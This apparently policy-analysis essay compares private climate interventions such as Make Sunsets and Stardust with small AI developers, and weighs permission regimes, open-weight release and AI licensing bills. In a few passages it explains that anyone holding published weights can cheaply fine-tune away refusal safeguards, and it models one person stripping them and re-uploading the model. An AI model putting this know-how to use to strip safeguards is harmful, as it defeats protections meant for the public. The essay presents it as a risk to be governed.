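# Private climate interventions as a precedent for governing small AI developers

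## Small climate operators and small AI developers

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate reflection of a little sunlight back to space to cool the Earth. Scientists have considered the idea since the 1960s, mostly as something governments might one day do. Private companies have entered the field since 2022, and one has sent small amounts of sulfur dioxide into the upper atmosphere without waiting for any government's approval. In 2012, an American businessman tried to draw carbon dioxide out of the air by fertilising a patch of the Pacific Ocean. The people behind these ventures are small actors, meaning individuals, startups or small groups without the resources of a state or a large company.

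A handful of large companies train the most capable AI systems, but individuals and small labs also train, alter and publish models, often without anyone's permission. People who worry about this disagree on the remedy. Some would require small developers to get permission first, some would regulate large companies and mostly leave small ones alone, and some think early bans do more harm than the thing they ban. A similar problem has already arisen on a small scale in climate intervention, so the record there may help in choosing between these positions.

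### How particles in the stratosphere cool the Earth

The most studied form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection, the release of reflective particles, or of a gas that forms them, about 20 km up. The usual candidate is sulfur dioxide, which volcanoes also emit. Over about a month, the gas oxidises to sulfur trioxide, which quickly combines with water to form fine droplets of sulfuric acid (Parson and Keith 2024, *Solar Geoengineering*). The droplets scatter sunlight, some of it back to space. Scattering about one percent of incoming sunlight would offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases.

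The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was a natural version of the experiment. Its sulfur dioxide spread through the global stratosphere, and the world cooled by about half a degree Celsius the following year, according to Michigan Public's *Startups want to cool Earth by reflecting sunlight*.

Altitude matters because droplets last longer higher up. Sulfur pollution near the ground also reflects sunlight, but it stays in the air for only a few days. At 20 km the droplets stay up for more than a year and a half. The amount aloft is roughly the release rate multiplied by the lifetime, and a droplet scatters light about equally well at any height, so a lifetime a hundred times longer gives the same cooling with a hundredth of the material, as Parson and Keith point out. This is the main reason the direct cost is low. Sulfur is cheap, little of it has to be lifted, and the aircraft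 could use existing engine and airframe technology, although nobody has yet built a suitable fleet.

The long lifetime also makes the effect worldwide. Winds carry the particles around the globe and mix material from different sources within weeks, so a country cannot cool only itself. The cooling is also uneven. If an operator put most of the material into one hemisphere, the belt of heavy tropical rain would shift, with large climate disruptions far from the point of release.

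A small actor can start a climate intervention cheaply but could not afford to stop or reverse global warming. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the cost of doing so at $1–10 billion a year, which is tiny compared with the damage from warming but far beyond a startup's means. That figure excludes side effects such as ozone loss and changes in rainfall. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) covers research that also concludes rogue players probably could not take control of the planet's temperature.

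### Three private interventions

In July 2012 the businessman Russ George dumped 100 tons of powdered iron sulfate into the Pacific from a ship off Haida Gwaii, an archipelago in western Canada. Iron feeds plankton, and George wanted to cause an algal bloom that would absorb carbon dioxide. The other cases here target sunlight instead of carbon dioxide. Skibba (2025), in *Reach for the Stardust?*, calls the decision unilateral, notes that some people thought it illegal, and describes the release as the largest known geoengineering experiment up to that time. George did not repeat it. According to DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026), several American startups had also hoped to sell carbon credits from iron fertilisation, until governments moved against commercial use in 2013.

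Make Sunsets is a two-person firm. Luke Iseman, a serial entrepreneur who took the idea from a science fiction novel, founded it in 2022 and runs it with Andrew Song. In 2024 they employed no scientists. They fill weather balloons with helium and sulfur dioxide, sometimes from a camper van in a car park, and the balloons burst in the stratosphere and release the gas. The firm sells each gram as a "cooling credit", priced at $10 in 2024, and claims that a gram offsets the warming from one tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. SRM360's *Make Sunsets* counts more than 870 buyers. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, by Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign group opposed to the technology, says that the firm has offered no scientific evidence for the claim and that its first flights, from Baja California in 2022, took place without consent from the Mexican government or local communities. Mexico then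 announced a ban and the firm moved its launches to the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about them in 2025. Iseman told Michigan Public that he has an obligation to cool the planet, but also admitted that the work is partly a performance. By then the firm had raised more than $1.2 million in venture capital. The physical effect is too small to measure. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* records that the firm had released about 0.1 tons of sulfur dioxide in all by the time it replied to the agency. Launches continued at least until February 2026, but the firm may not last much longer. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reported in December that it had 13 months of cash left.

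Stardust Solutions has so far behaved differently. The company started in 2023, works in Israel and is legally based in the United States. Its leader, Yanai Yedvab, is a former deputy chief scientist at Israel's atomic energy commission. It has raised $75 million and wants governments as its customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Its staff of about 25 physicists, chemists and engineers are developing solid particles to replace sulfates, along with equipment to spread them from aircraft. The company kept the particles' composition secret until May 2026, when it published papers naming amorphous silica, a common food additive, and calcium carbonate, which occurs in rocks and shells. Some of the scientists quoted in SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* liked parts of the work, but several thought its safety conclusions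 premature. Yedvab has called the technology "the sole viable option humanity has to stop global warming" in the coming decades. He told DW that Stardust would work only with governments that have adequate rules, and that governments would decide on any deployment. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026), written by the company's own researchers, calls deployment premature and proposes chemical tags that would let anyone trace a particle to its maker. Skibba reported that in February 2025 the company posted seven principles on its website, including a commitment to prioritise safety.

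It is unclear how much weight to put on Stardust's promise to wait for governments to decide on its technology, because the company has a large financial stake in the decision. Peterson and Nicholson (2025), in *SRM Governance Horizons*, report that Stardust aims to have a deployable system by 2030, and its former governance consultant, Janos Pasztor, has warned that investors may get no return if governments decide against the technology. No government has yet refused it, so the promise remains untested.

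### Weights, compute and release

The AI models behind modern chatbots are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called model weights. To train a model, the developer has it predict what comes next in a text, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model.

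Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Engineers often estimate it as six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion fragments would need about 8 × 10²² FLOP. Some laws set a compute threshold, above which legal duties apply, because training compute roughly indicates how capable a model is likely to be.

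Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change what it does. A hobbyist might use it to teach a model medical vocabulary or a new tone of voice. By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning the model above on 10 million fragments would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 1/200,000 of the compute used in its original training. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that anyone with the weights can remove such safeguards by fine-tuning at minimal cost. Users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident, and standard tests often miss the damage.

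All of this requires access to the weights. Many companies keep their weights private and let customers send requests to the company's own computers, where staff can watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. People often loosely call such models "open source", though the developer may still withhold the training data and code. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer cannot recall them. Licence terms can forbid particular uses, but they are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese users used Meta's open models for military purposes that the licence prohibited.

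"Small AI developer" can mean at least three different things, and much confusion comes from running them together:

- A person who fine-tunes a published model. This needs a dataset, some skill and modest hardware, bought or rented. Nearly all of the model's ability comes from the original developer, and the individual's contribution may be no more than a change of purpose or the loss of a safeguard. If the result stays on one computer it affects few people, though that person can also put it online.

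- A startup that trains its own model. It has to find money, engineers and a large number of specialised chips, so it deals with investors and suppliers who know roughly what it is doing. If it keeps the weights private, it can correct the model or switch it off.

- A small lab that publishes weights for others to alter. Its staff may test the model carefully, but what matters afterwards is what strangers do with it, and the lab has no control over them. Some startups turn into this kind of lab on the day they upload a file.

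Even publishers vary widely. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times larger than others. One seemed designed only for low cost and good performance, while another came from a company explicitly working towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the full range of human abilities. A rule written for one of these could easily work badly for the other.

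### Why people compare the two, and how far the comparison goes

Small climate operators and small AI developers are alike in three ways. First, it costs little to start launching balloons or fine-tuning models. Second, the effects cross borders, because particles drift and model files can be downloaded anywhere. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear technology, where rare materials and complex plants slow the spread. Third, both can often act without prior permission. Iseman telephones the US aviation regulator before each launch and files a yearly report with the weather agency, but he does not ask either for approval. In AI, as Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025, one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Officials may not even know which developers to contact. According to *A Framework for the Private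 Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ability to develop AI is spreading quickly to smaller actors whose practices a state will struggle to see.

Pairing Make Sunsets with a developer that fine-tunes models, and Stardust with a startup that trains its own, is only an inference, and the comparison with fine-tuning breaks down. Make Sunsets has to lift every gram itself, and its effect grows only with the mass it lifts. A fine-tuner starts with a model that someone else produced in a very large training run. The climate equivalent would be a fleet of high-altitude aircraft that anyone could download for free. A small lab that publishes its weights has no good climate counterpart, because sulfur dioxide can't be copied and falls out of the stratosphere within a year or two.

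A precedent can be useful despite differences like these. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that much of their value did not depend on close similarity. Nuclear history gave researchers concepts for describing strategic behaviour and warnings about approaches that had failed, and it made ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. The nuclear comparison is also weak on released model weights, which have no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

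Hatz also lists the standard reasons for caution in drawing lessons from history. There is no counterfactual, so nobody can test whether Make Sunsets would still have launched in 2022 if Mexico had had a permit system. The historical record may mislead, and there is often only one case to study. The climate record has three, but one concerned the ocean and another operator has yet to release its particles over a wide area. The record is probably also skewed toward operators who want attention, which makes it poor evidence about those who don't. Make Sunsets sells credits to the public and so has reason to advertise, whereas Michigan Public found it unclear how many groups were working on solar geoengineering because some kept their projects quiet.

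Very little published work compares the two fields directly, and most of it is not about small actors. The fullest attempt is a 2023 case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Its author, Jeffrey Heninger, asked why nobody had deployed geoengineering when its benefits were perhaps $1–10 trillion a year. He concluded that opposition from climate scientists and campaigners had stifled research, and that large countries would not act without that research. He saw similarities to advanced AI in that the potential benefits far exceed the direct costs, a single actor could do something with global consequences, and governance was unclear or absent. The last point is less true of AI now that the European Union has a law covering general-purpose models. The study considered global organisations, large countries, coastal cities and oil companies, but not startups or individuals.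 It states that no outdoor experiments were under way, although the two men behind Make Sunsets had already flown their first balloons. The omission is defensible because the flights were not scientific experiments. The study is therefore evidence of restraint among actors who could really change the climate, but Make Sunsets did not show the same restraint.

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) combined Heninger's study with others on nuclear power and on vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Korzekwa most expected the lesson about the power of social norms to carry over to AI. An oil executive who secretly financed aerosol flights would look like a film villain, and a company that built AI in defiance of regulation might come to be seen in a similar way. Korzekwa had doubts, though. The taboo on geoengineering worked on a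 small research community at an early stage, whereas many people have already staked their careers on AI. It was also unclear who could have profited from geoengineering, so the restraint may show only that nobody was very tempted. Companies can profit from AI much more directly.

*When Governance Lags* (Peterson and Nicholson, 2026) makes the comparison in the opposite direction, choosing AI as one of three technologies from which people working on solar geoengineering might learn, alongside gene editing and carbon dioxide removal. It offers such comparisons for orientation rather than prediction, and warns against assuming that a past solution will transfer. Peterson and Nicholson's organisation, the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), draws fairly general lessons from other risky technologies. Its *Governance Analogies from High-Risk Technologies*, for example,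 says that binding law can prevent unilateral action but may take decades to build, while voluntary codes can be introduced sooner but lack enforcement.

One of Korzekwa's reservations, that a single powerful AI system might pose a global risk by itself, is particularly relevant to small actors. With most earlier technologies, the danger grew with the amount built, so two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one. The same is true of balloon flights, so a rule that stopped nine out of ten similarly sized operators would prevent most of the harm. If one AI system could pose a global risk, Korzekwa argues, norms and regulation that worked as well as they have for nuclear power would still not be good enough.

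## The view that small actors should need permission first

Supporters of this view think nobody should start a climate intervention that affects other countries, or publish an AI model capable of serious harm, until a public body has agreed. Their simplest reason is that catching most offenders afterwards is not much use if a single AI system could do harm on a global scale. Iseman already tells American agencies about his balloons, but the decision is still his, and supporters of permission want a public body to be able to refuse.

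The usual alternative to requiring permission is to let people act and make them pay for any damage. This works badly when the damage is large and the actor is small. A two-person company could not compensate a country whose rains had failed, even if a court could establish that the company was to blame. Once the likely damages exceed everything an actor owns, the prospect of owing even more gives it no further reason to be careful.

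Two theories strengthen the case for requiring permission: the free-driver model, which describes actors who want different things, and the unilateralist's curse, which describes actors who want the same thing but disagree about whether a particular step will help.

### When one actor can set the level for everyone

Economists usually describe climate change as a free-rider problem. Cutting emissions is expensive and everyone shares the benefit, so each country would rather let others pay, and the world cuts too little. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), the economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that solar geoengineering has nearly the opposite problem. It is cheap enough for one country to do alone, so the world might end up with too much of it.

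In Weitzman's model, each country has a preferred amount of cooling. Any country can add cooling at no cost, and none can remove what another has added. Suppose three countries want 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5°C of cooling. The first stops when the total reaches 0.2°C and the second at 0.5°C, but the third continues alone to 1.5°C. The world gets the amount preferred by the country that wants the most cooling, known as the free driver, rather than the middle preference of 0.5°C.

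To measure this harm, Weitzman assumed that people lose more from a degree too much than from a degree too little. He suggested a ratio of three to one, so each excess degree lowers welfare by 0.75 units and each missing degree lowers it by 0.25. The table applies these penalties to the three actors above, assuming they have equal populations.

| Cooling the world gets | Loss to the actor wanting 0.2°C | Loss to the actor wanting 0.5°C | Loss to the actor wanting 1.5°C | Total loss |
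|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.55 |
| 0.2°C | 0 | 0.075 | 0.325 | 0.40 |
| 0.5°C | 0.225 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| 1.5°C | 0.975 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.725 |

The best result here is 0.2°C. The free driver's choice leads to losses more than four times as large as the best result, and about three times as large as having no geoengineering. The second comparison depends on the numbers used, and Weitzman noted that a world with a free driver can still be better off than one with no cooling.

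Weitzman's remedy was a vote in which raising the amount of cooling would need three quarters of the votes and lowering it only one quarter. He proved that, with the penalties above, the amount chosen this way also minimises total loss. All three actors in the example would vote to go from nothing to 0.2°C, but only two thirds would vote to go on to 0.5°C, so that motion would fail. He imagined a world assembly with votes in proportion to population and an executive that could penalise anyone who disobeyed. He agreed that this was almost surely naive, since countries have rarely let an international vote bind them. The proof also requires everyone to have the same ratio of penalties, and he could offer no strong reason to expect that.

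The result changes if actors can undo each other's cooling. If undoing it is free, the actor who wants 0.2°C removes whatever the actor who wants 1.5°C has added, the second actor adds it back, and the model has no stable outcome. Weitzman set this case aside because reversing someone else's geoengineering would be difficult. If reversal were possible but expensive, the amount of cooling would probably depend on who could afford to continue longest.

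Weitzman was writing about countries, and he thought any determined state with a medium-sized economy could carry out solar geoengineering if nobody opposed it. Make Sunsets isn't a free driver because it cannot choose the world's temperature. Stardust could matter more, although it promises to leave deployment to governments. If it sells a finished system, a government that wants to hold warming to 1.5°C will no longer have to spend years developing its own, so more governments could become free drivers.

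### When everyone means well

Many people who act alone on the climate, or who publish AI models, believe they are doing good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that when any member of a group can take a step that affects all the others, and each acts on personal judgment, the group takes the step more often than it should, even if everyone cares only about the common good. Only one person has to go ahead, and that person is likely to be the one who has most overrated the step.

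"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of a team of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The details soon become widely known despite the others' caution.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the winner's curse, a similar effect in auctions. The winner has bid more than anyone else thought the item was worth, so may well have paid too much.

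The arithmetic is simple if the actors judge independently. Let p be the chance that one actor wrongly thinks a harmful step is good. The chance that this actor holds back is 1 − p, the chance that all N actors hold back is (1 − p)ᴺ, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each actor independently has a 1% chance of making a mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 5% for five actors and 63% for a hundred. The risk rises because more actors could make a mistake, even though each is equally careful.

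The formula also shows how much permission could help. If a reviewer independently caught nine out of ten mistakes, p would fall to 0.1% and the risk with a hundred actors would drop from 63% to about 10%. Letting only ten of the hundred act would reduce it by about the same amount. Without a reviewer, each of the hundred would have to cut their own chance of error to about 0.01% to bring the group's risk down to 1%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of restraint in their principle of conformity, under which people should hold back enough that the group as a whole acts about as often as it should. That principle relies on people being conscientious, whereas a licensing law would apply to everyone.

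Real actors do not judge independently, which lowers the risk that at least one of them takes a harmful step. If all hundred reach the same verdict because they rely on the same study, the risk is 1% however many there are. If there is a 50% chance that they all share one judgment and a 50% chance that they all judge separately, the risk is about 32%. But a flaw in a shared source misleads everyone at once, and asking a colleague won't reveal it. AI developers often use the same public tests. Since standard tests often miss the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards, many developers could wrongly conclude that the same kind of model is safe.

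Being able to undo a step also has mixed effects. If someone else can quickly reverse a harmful act, the mistake doesn't last long. But if anyone in a group of a hundred can cancel a beneficial step, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, somebody will cancel it 63% of the time. A general right to veto or reverse other people's projects can therefore block good ones too easily, which is a reason to give the decision to one body rather than give everyone a veto.

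Sharing information should help with the unilateralist's curse, because people with the same goal and the same evidence ought to reach more similar conclusions. It would help much less with a free driver, who may understand what other countries want and still prefer 1.5°C.

The history of Make Sunsets seems to fit the unilateralist's curse. Thousands of atmospheric scientists know enough to put sulfur dioxide in a balloon, and almost all of them have chosen not to launch one, but Iseman and Song went ahead. However, this is only one case, and the theory assumes purely altruistic motives. The two founders also had credits to sell, so the profit motive may partly explain what happened in Mexico.

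### Refusing permission altogether

Some opponents of solar geoengineering think no existing body could legitimately approve it. In January 2022, a group of scholars led by the political scientist Frank Biermann began a campaign for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. Governments that joined would promise to give no public money for developing the technology, ban outdoor experiments on their territory, refuse to grant patents for it or deploy systems that others had developed, and oppose making it a policy option in international institutions. They could still fund ordinary climate research.

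The campaign makes three arguments. The first is that nobody understands the risks well enough, especially how the effects would vary between regions. The second is that the hope of a cheap fix may weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions. The third is that a fair decision would need the consent, for decades, of countries with very different interests, including poor ones, and the present international system has no way to get it. Weitzman and the campaign differ on this last point. He thought governments should start designing a decision-making body before they needed one, whereas Biermann's group doubts that such a body could be fair and would rather prevent the technology from being developed.

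The agreement would affect startups mostly through its rules on experiments and patents. Make Sunsets could not legally launch from a member country. Stardust could not test outdoors there or patent its particles, and its investors would have less reason to wait. Refusing patents might also encourage secrecy. An inventor has to publish the details of an invention to patent it, so a company that can't get a patent has more reason to keep those details secret, as Stardust did at first.

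The obvious weakness of such an agreement is that a government wanting 1.5°C of cooling would not sign it. Supporters can answer that a government acting alone (a "free driver") needs a working technology, which may not exist without public money, patents and field trials. Heninger's conclusion that opposition had stifled research partly supports this answer, but the opposition did not stop anyone from filling balloons, which requires hardly any research.

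Critics of the startups also argue that for-profit geoengineering follows naturally from market-led climate policy. For decades, governments have encouraged companies to treat the climate as something to trade in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Once a company can buy a credit for a tonne that somebody else has removed or avoided, an entrepreneur has a reason to look for the cheapest activity that might qualify for one. The iron fertilisation startups and Make Sunsets both fit this pattern. If the argument is right, a regulator could curb much of this activity by refusing to recognise such credits, without having to track down balloon launches. The argument fits Stardust less well, because a government with no carbon market might still want to buy the company's system.

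### Publishing model weights

Both theories apply to AI most directly when a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights. Uploading a file costs almost nothing, and what other people do with it affects everyone, including those who never download it. Publishing weights also fits Weitzman's assumption of irreversibility better than geoengineering does, because copies of a file can last longer than sulfur stays in the stratosphere.

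The equivalent of the free driver is the most permissive developer. Suppose one company has a model that scores 90 for capability but is unwilling to publish anything above 40. Another has a model that scores 60 and publishes everything. A small lab has a model that scores 30 and also publishes everything. The public gets a model that scores 60, despite the first company's caution. The small lab is as permissive as the second company but doesn't change this result, because people can already download a better model. A developer's permissiveness raises the capability available to the public only if its model is more capable than the best public one.

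Safeguards are different because one person can remove them for everyone. Anyone who fine-tunes the published model starts with a model that scores 60, without having to build anything. If one person removes its safeguards and uploads the result, everyone can have a model that scores 60 and refuses nothing. Suppose 20,000 people fine-tune the model and each has a one in 10,000 chance of doing this, whether from malice or from a belief that the safeguards are foolish. The chance that at least one does is 86%. A permission rule for fine-tuners would have to stop nearly all of them to make much difference, whereas a rule about the original release has to reach only the few developers with something new to publish.

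In the best-known early case, some small actors held back a model and others released one. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and, because it feared misuse, published it in stages over the next nine months, with the largest version last. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his own copy and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, trained another and released it in August, about ten weeks before OpenAI published its largest version. Their release made a model of that size available to anyone, even though OpenAI and Leahy had both decided to wait.

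### Proposals to license or cap AI development

The mildest proposals concern how a developer releases a model. Under tiered release, the developer widens access in steps. It might test the model privately, then serve it to customers from its own computers, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming has turned up. Özcan and colleagues favour a system like this, with the degree of openness depending on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Tiered release lets people gather evidence while the developer can still withdraw the model. But when the steps are voluntary, one impatient developer can defeat the purpose, as happened with GPT-2. Tiered release becomes a permission system only when a regulator decides whether a model may move to the next step.

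A far stricter proposal, from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would control training itself. The institute considers extinction a likely result of using present methods to build AI much smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The draft also bans post-training, which includes fine-tuning, above 10²³ FLOP. Without this limit, a developer could do a large amount of new training on weights that are already public.

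These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement would have prohibited training either. Training the 7-billion-weight model described earlier, at 8 × 10²² FLOP, would need approval, so the system would cover a startup that trains a fairly modest model. A hobbyist who fine-tunes that model with 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP would use 1/25,000 of the compute at which monitoring begins. So even this proposal, which would stop most of the leading companies' work, would not require a person to get permission before removing a published model's safeguards.

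To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. The chip rule would therefore make it very slow for a small group to break the absolute ban in secret, but it would not physically prevent the group from carrying out a run that legally needs approval.

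Scher and colleagues expect the limits to weaken over time. Better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. If this continued, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. They would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training, which they estimate only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technology. They also accept that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI and that governments could abuse the monitoring. Their case depends on superintelligence being an exception, and a reader who thinks the chance of extinction is very small will probably think the agreement sacrifices far too much.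 In 2025 they saw no political will for the full agreement and suggested that governments build up to it in stages.

American legislators have come closer to requiring permission than most people would have expected a year ago. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, proposed a federal testing programme, largely to give Congress evidence for later rules. By December 2026 Congress had three more ambitious bills before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a true licensing law, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the Trump administration's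 current practice into law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both acts would rely on independent organisations to do the testing.

The third bill is the SAFE AI Act, short for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence. Two Democrats and a Republican released an outline in November and a discussion draft around the start of December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, could also require companies to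 limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of AI research.

On an ordinary reading, publishing weights is a form of release, so a developer covered by the SAFE AI Act would have to pass the tests before uploading them. Whether the bill would affect small developers is less clear. In the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors refer to frontier labs, the companies with the most advanced models, and mention neither open weights nor small firms. Some existing laws exempt small developers outright.

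Timing would also matter more for open-weight models than for others. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but according to Hashim and colleagues, most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. An emergency order can do very little about weights that people have already downloaded, so for open-weight models the test before release provides nearly all the protection.

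Not everyone in the industry wants a stronger power to refuse permission. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, circulated its own draft bill in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now.

### Good steps that only one actor can see

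The main reply to the unilateralist's curse is that the same reasoning would block steps that only one actor recognises as beneficial. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases this reply partly on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues, who were not at all sure that their principle would have helped if people had followed it in the past. Mavericks and dissidents often began what people now regard as progress, while most of their contemporaries were hostile.

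Suppose ten actors each have a 10% chance of recognising that an unpopular step would be good. If any of them may act alone, someone takes the step 65% of the time. If six of the ten must agree, they take it about once in 7,000 times. A majority-consent rule would therefore prevent nearly every harmful step, but also nearly every good step that few actors recognise as good.

Whether requiring permission is better depends on the size of the harm and the number of actors. Suppose good and harmful steps come up equally often, and each actor has a 10% chance of recognising a good one and a 1% chance of mistaking a harmful one for good. With ten actors, leaving people free to act is better than requiring majority consent unless a typical harmful step does more than about seven times as much damage as a typical good step does good. With a hundred actors, almost every good step is taken, but so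 are 63% of the harmful ones, and the break-even ratio falls to 1.6. The case for permission therefore gets stronger as more people gain access to the technology, even if their judgment is no worse.

Unlike a majority vote, a regulator can examine evidence, question the applicant and approve something that most people dislike. But it may be too cautious, because officials take the blame for disasters they approved and rarely for benefits they refused. How many good steps a permission system would prevent depends heavily on how well the regulator does its job, which neither theory covers.

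By this reasoning, a single Make Sunsets balloon does too little physical harm to justify requiring a licence, although a government might still want to require one so that nobody gets used to acting without consent. Most fine-tuning is harmless too. The case for prior permission is strongest for the first publication of weights more capable than any already public, because the possible harm is large, the developer can't take the weights back, and more groups can afford to train such a model each year. Even then, people who urge caution can misjudge the danger. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the versions already released.

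## The view that rules should fall on large actors

Most developers who could publish a model more capable than any already public are large. Supporters of a second view take this as a reason to regulate large actors and leave small ones mostly alone. They think serious harm usually takes resources that few people have. They also doubt that a regulator could monitor every hobbyist, and they point out that a rule that barely affects a large company can put a small one out of business.

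Detailed climate research on what an actor would need to cool the planet mostly supports the view that rules should fall on large actors, at least for large programmes.

### Who could cool the planet

In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) asked which actors could carry out a large programme without much help and against strong opposition. Their scenario is a programme that makes the world 1°C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise be, with cooling of about 0.5°C a decade, more than twice the rate of present warming. They don't think anyone should do this, but they chose it because some influential commentators have considered something similar and because it marks the outer limit of what seems politically realistic.

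The programme would need one to ten million tonnes of sulfur a year, spread over the tropics and subtropics of both hemispheres. A million tonnes of sulfur makes two million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, about 20 million times Make Sunsets' recorded total. Engineers have considered balloons, rockets and long hoses, but most now expect aircraft to be the practical method. The stratosphere starts higher in the tropics than elsewhere, and nobody makes an aircraft that can carry heavy loads that high on engines that keep burning in such thin air. Horton and colleagues estimate that the fleet would need between just under a hundred and several hundred aircraft, with more than twice as many engines.

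Only a few companies could design and build these aircraft. The leading manufacturers include Boeing, Airbus and Embraer for airframes, and General Electric and Rolls-Royce for engines. All of them depend heavily on their home governments for orders, finance and political support, so they would be very unlikely to develop the aircraft for a customer whose plans their government opposed. Horton and colleagues use this argument to rule out the rogue billionaire, whom the literature calls a "greenfinger". The largest companies and richest individuals might be able to afford the annual cost, but they would still have to buy the fleet from a manufacturer that depends on its government. The manufacturers are therefore a point of control, meaning a supplier, host or facility that an actor must use and that a government can regulate.

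That leaves ten states: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil. The true number may be lower. After Horton (2025) announced the article to an online discussion group in *New Paper on US, China, and Big Geoengineering*, the researcher Douglas MacMartin asked why it included countries that make no aircraft engines. Only the United States, China, Russia, France and Germany have companies on both of the article's lists, one for airframes and one for engines. The other five would have to buy either the airframes or the engines from another country, whose government could refuse.

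The list could also be too short. Schiff's *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Update* cites a 2025 paper by Duffey and colleagues, which found that existing aircraft could inject aerosol at high latitudes, where the stratosphere begins lower. Each tonne would cool the planet less there, so an operator would need more flights, but it could skip the long development of a new aircraft. More states might then qualify, though a startup would still need a large fleet and somewhere to fly it from.

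Airfields matter less. Six of the ten states already have access to bases at suitable latitudes in both hemispheres, India may be close enough to the equator to manage, and Germany, Japan and Canada are rich enough that they could probably arrange access.

### Keeping a programme going

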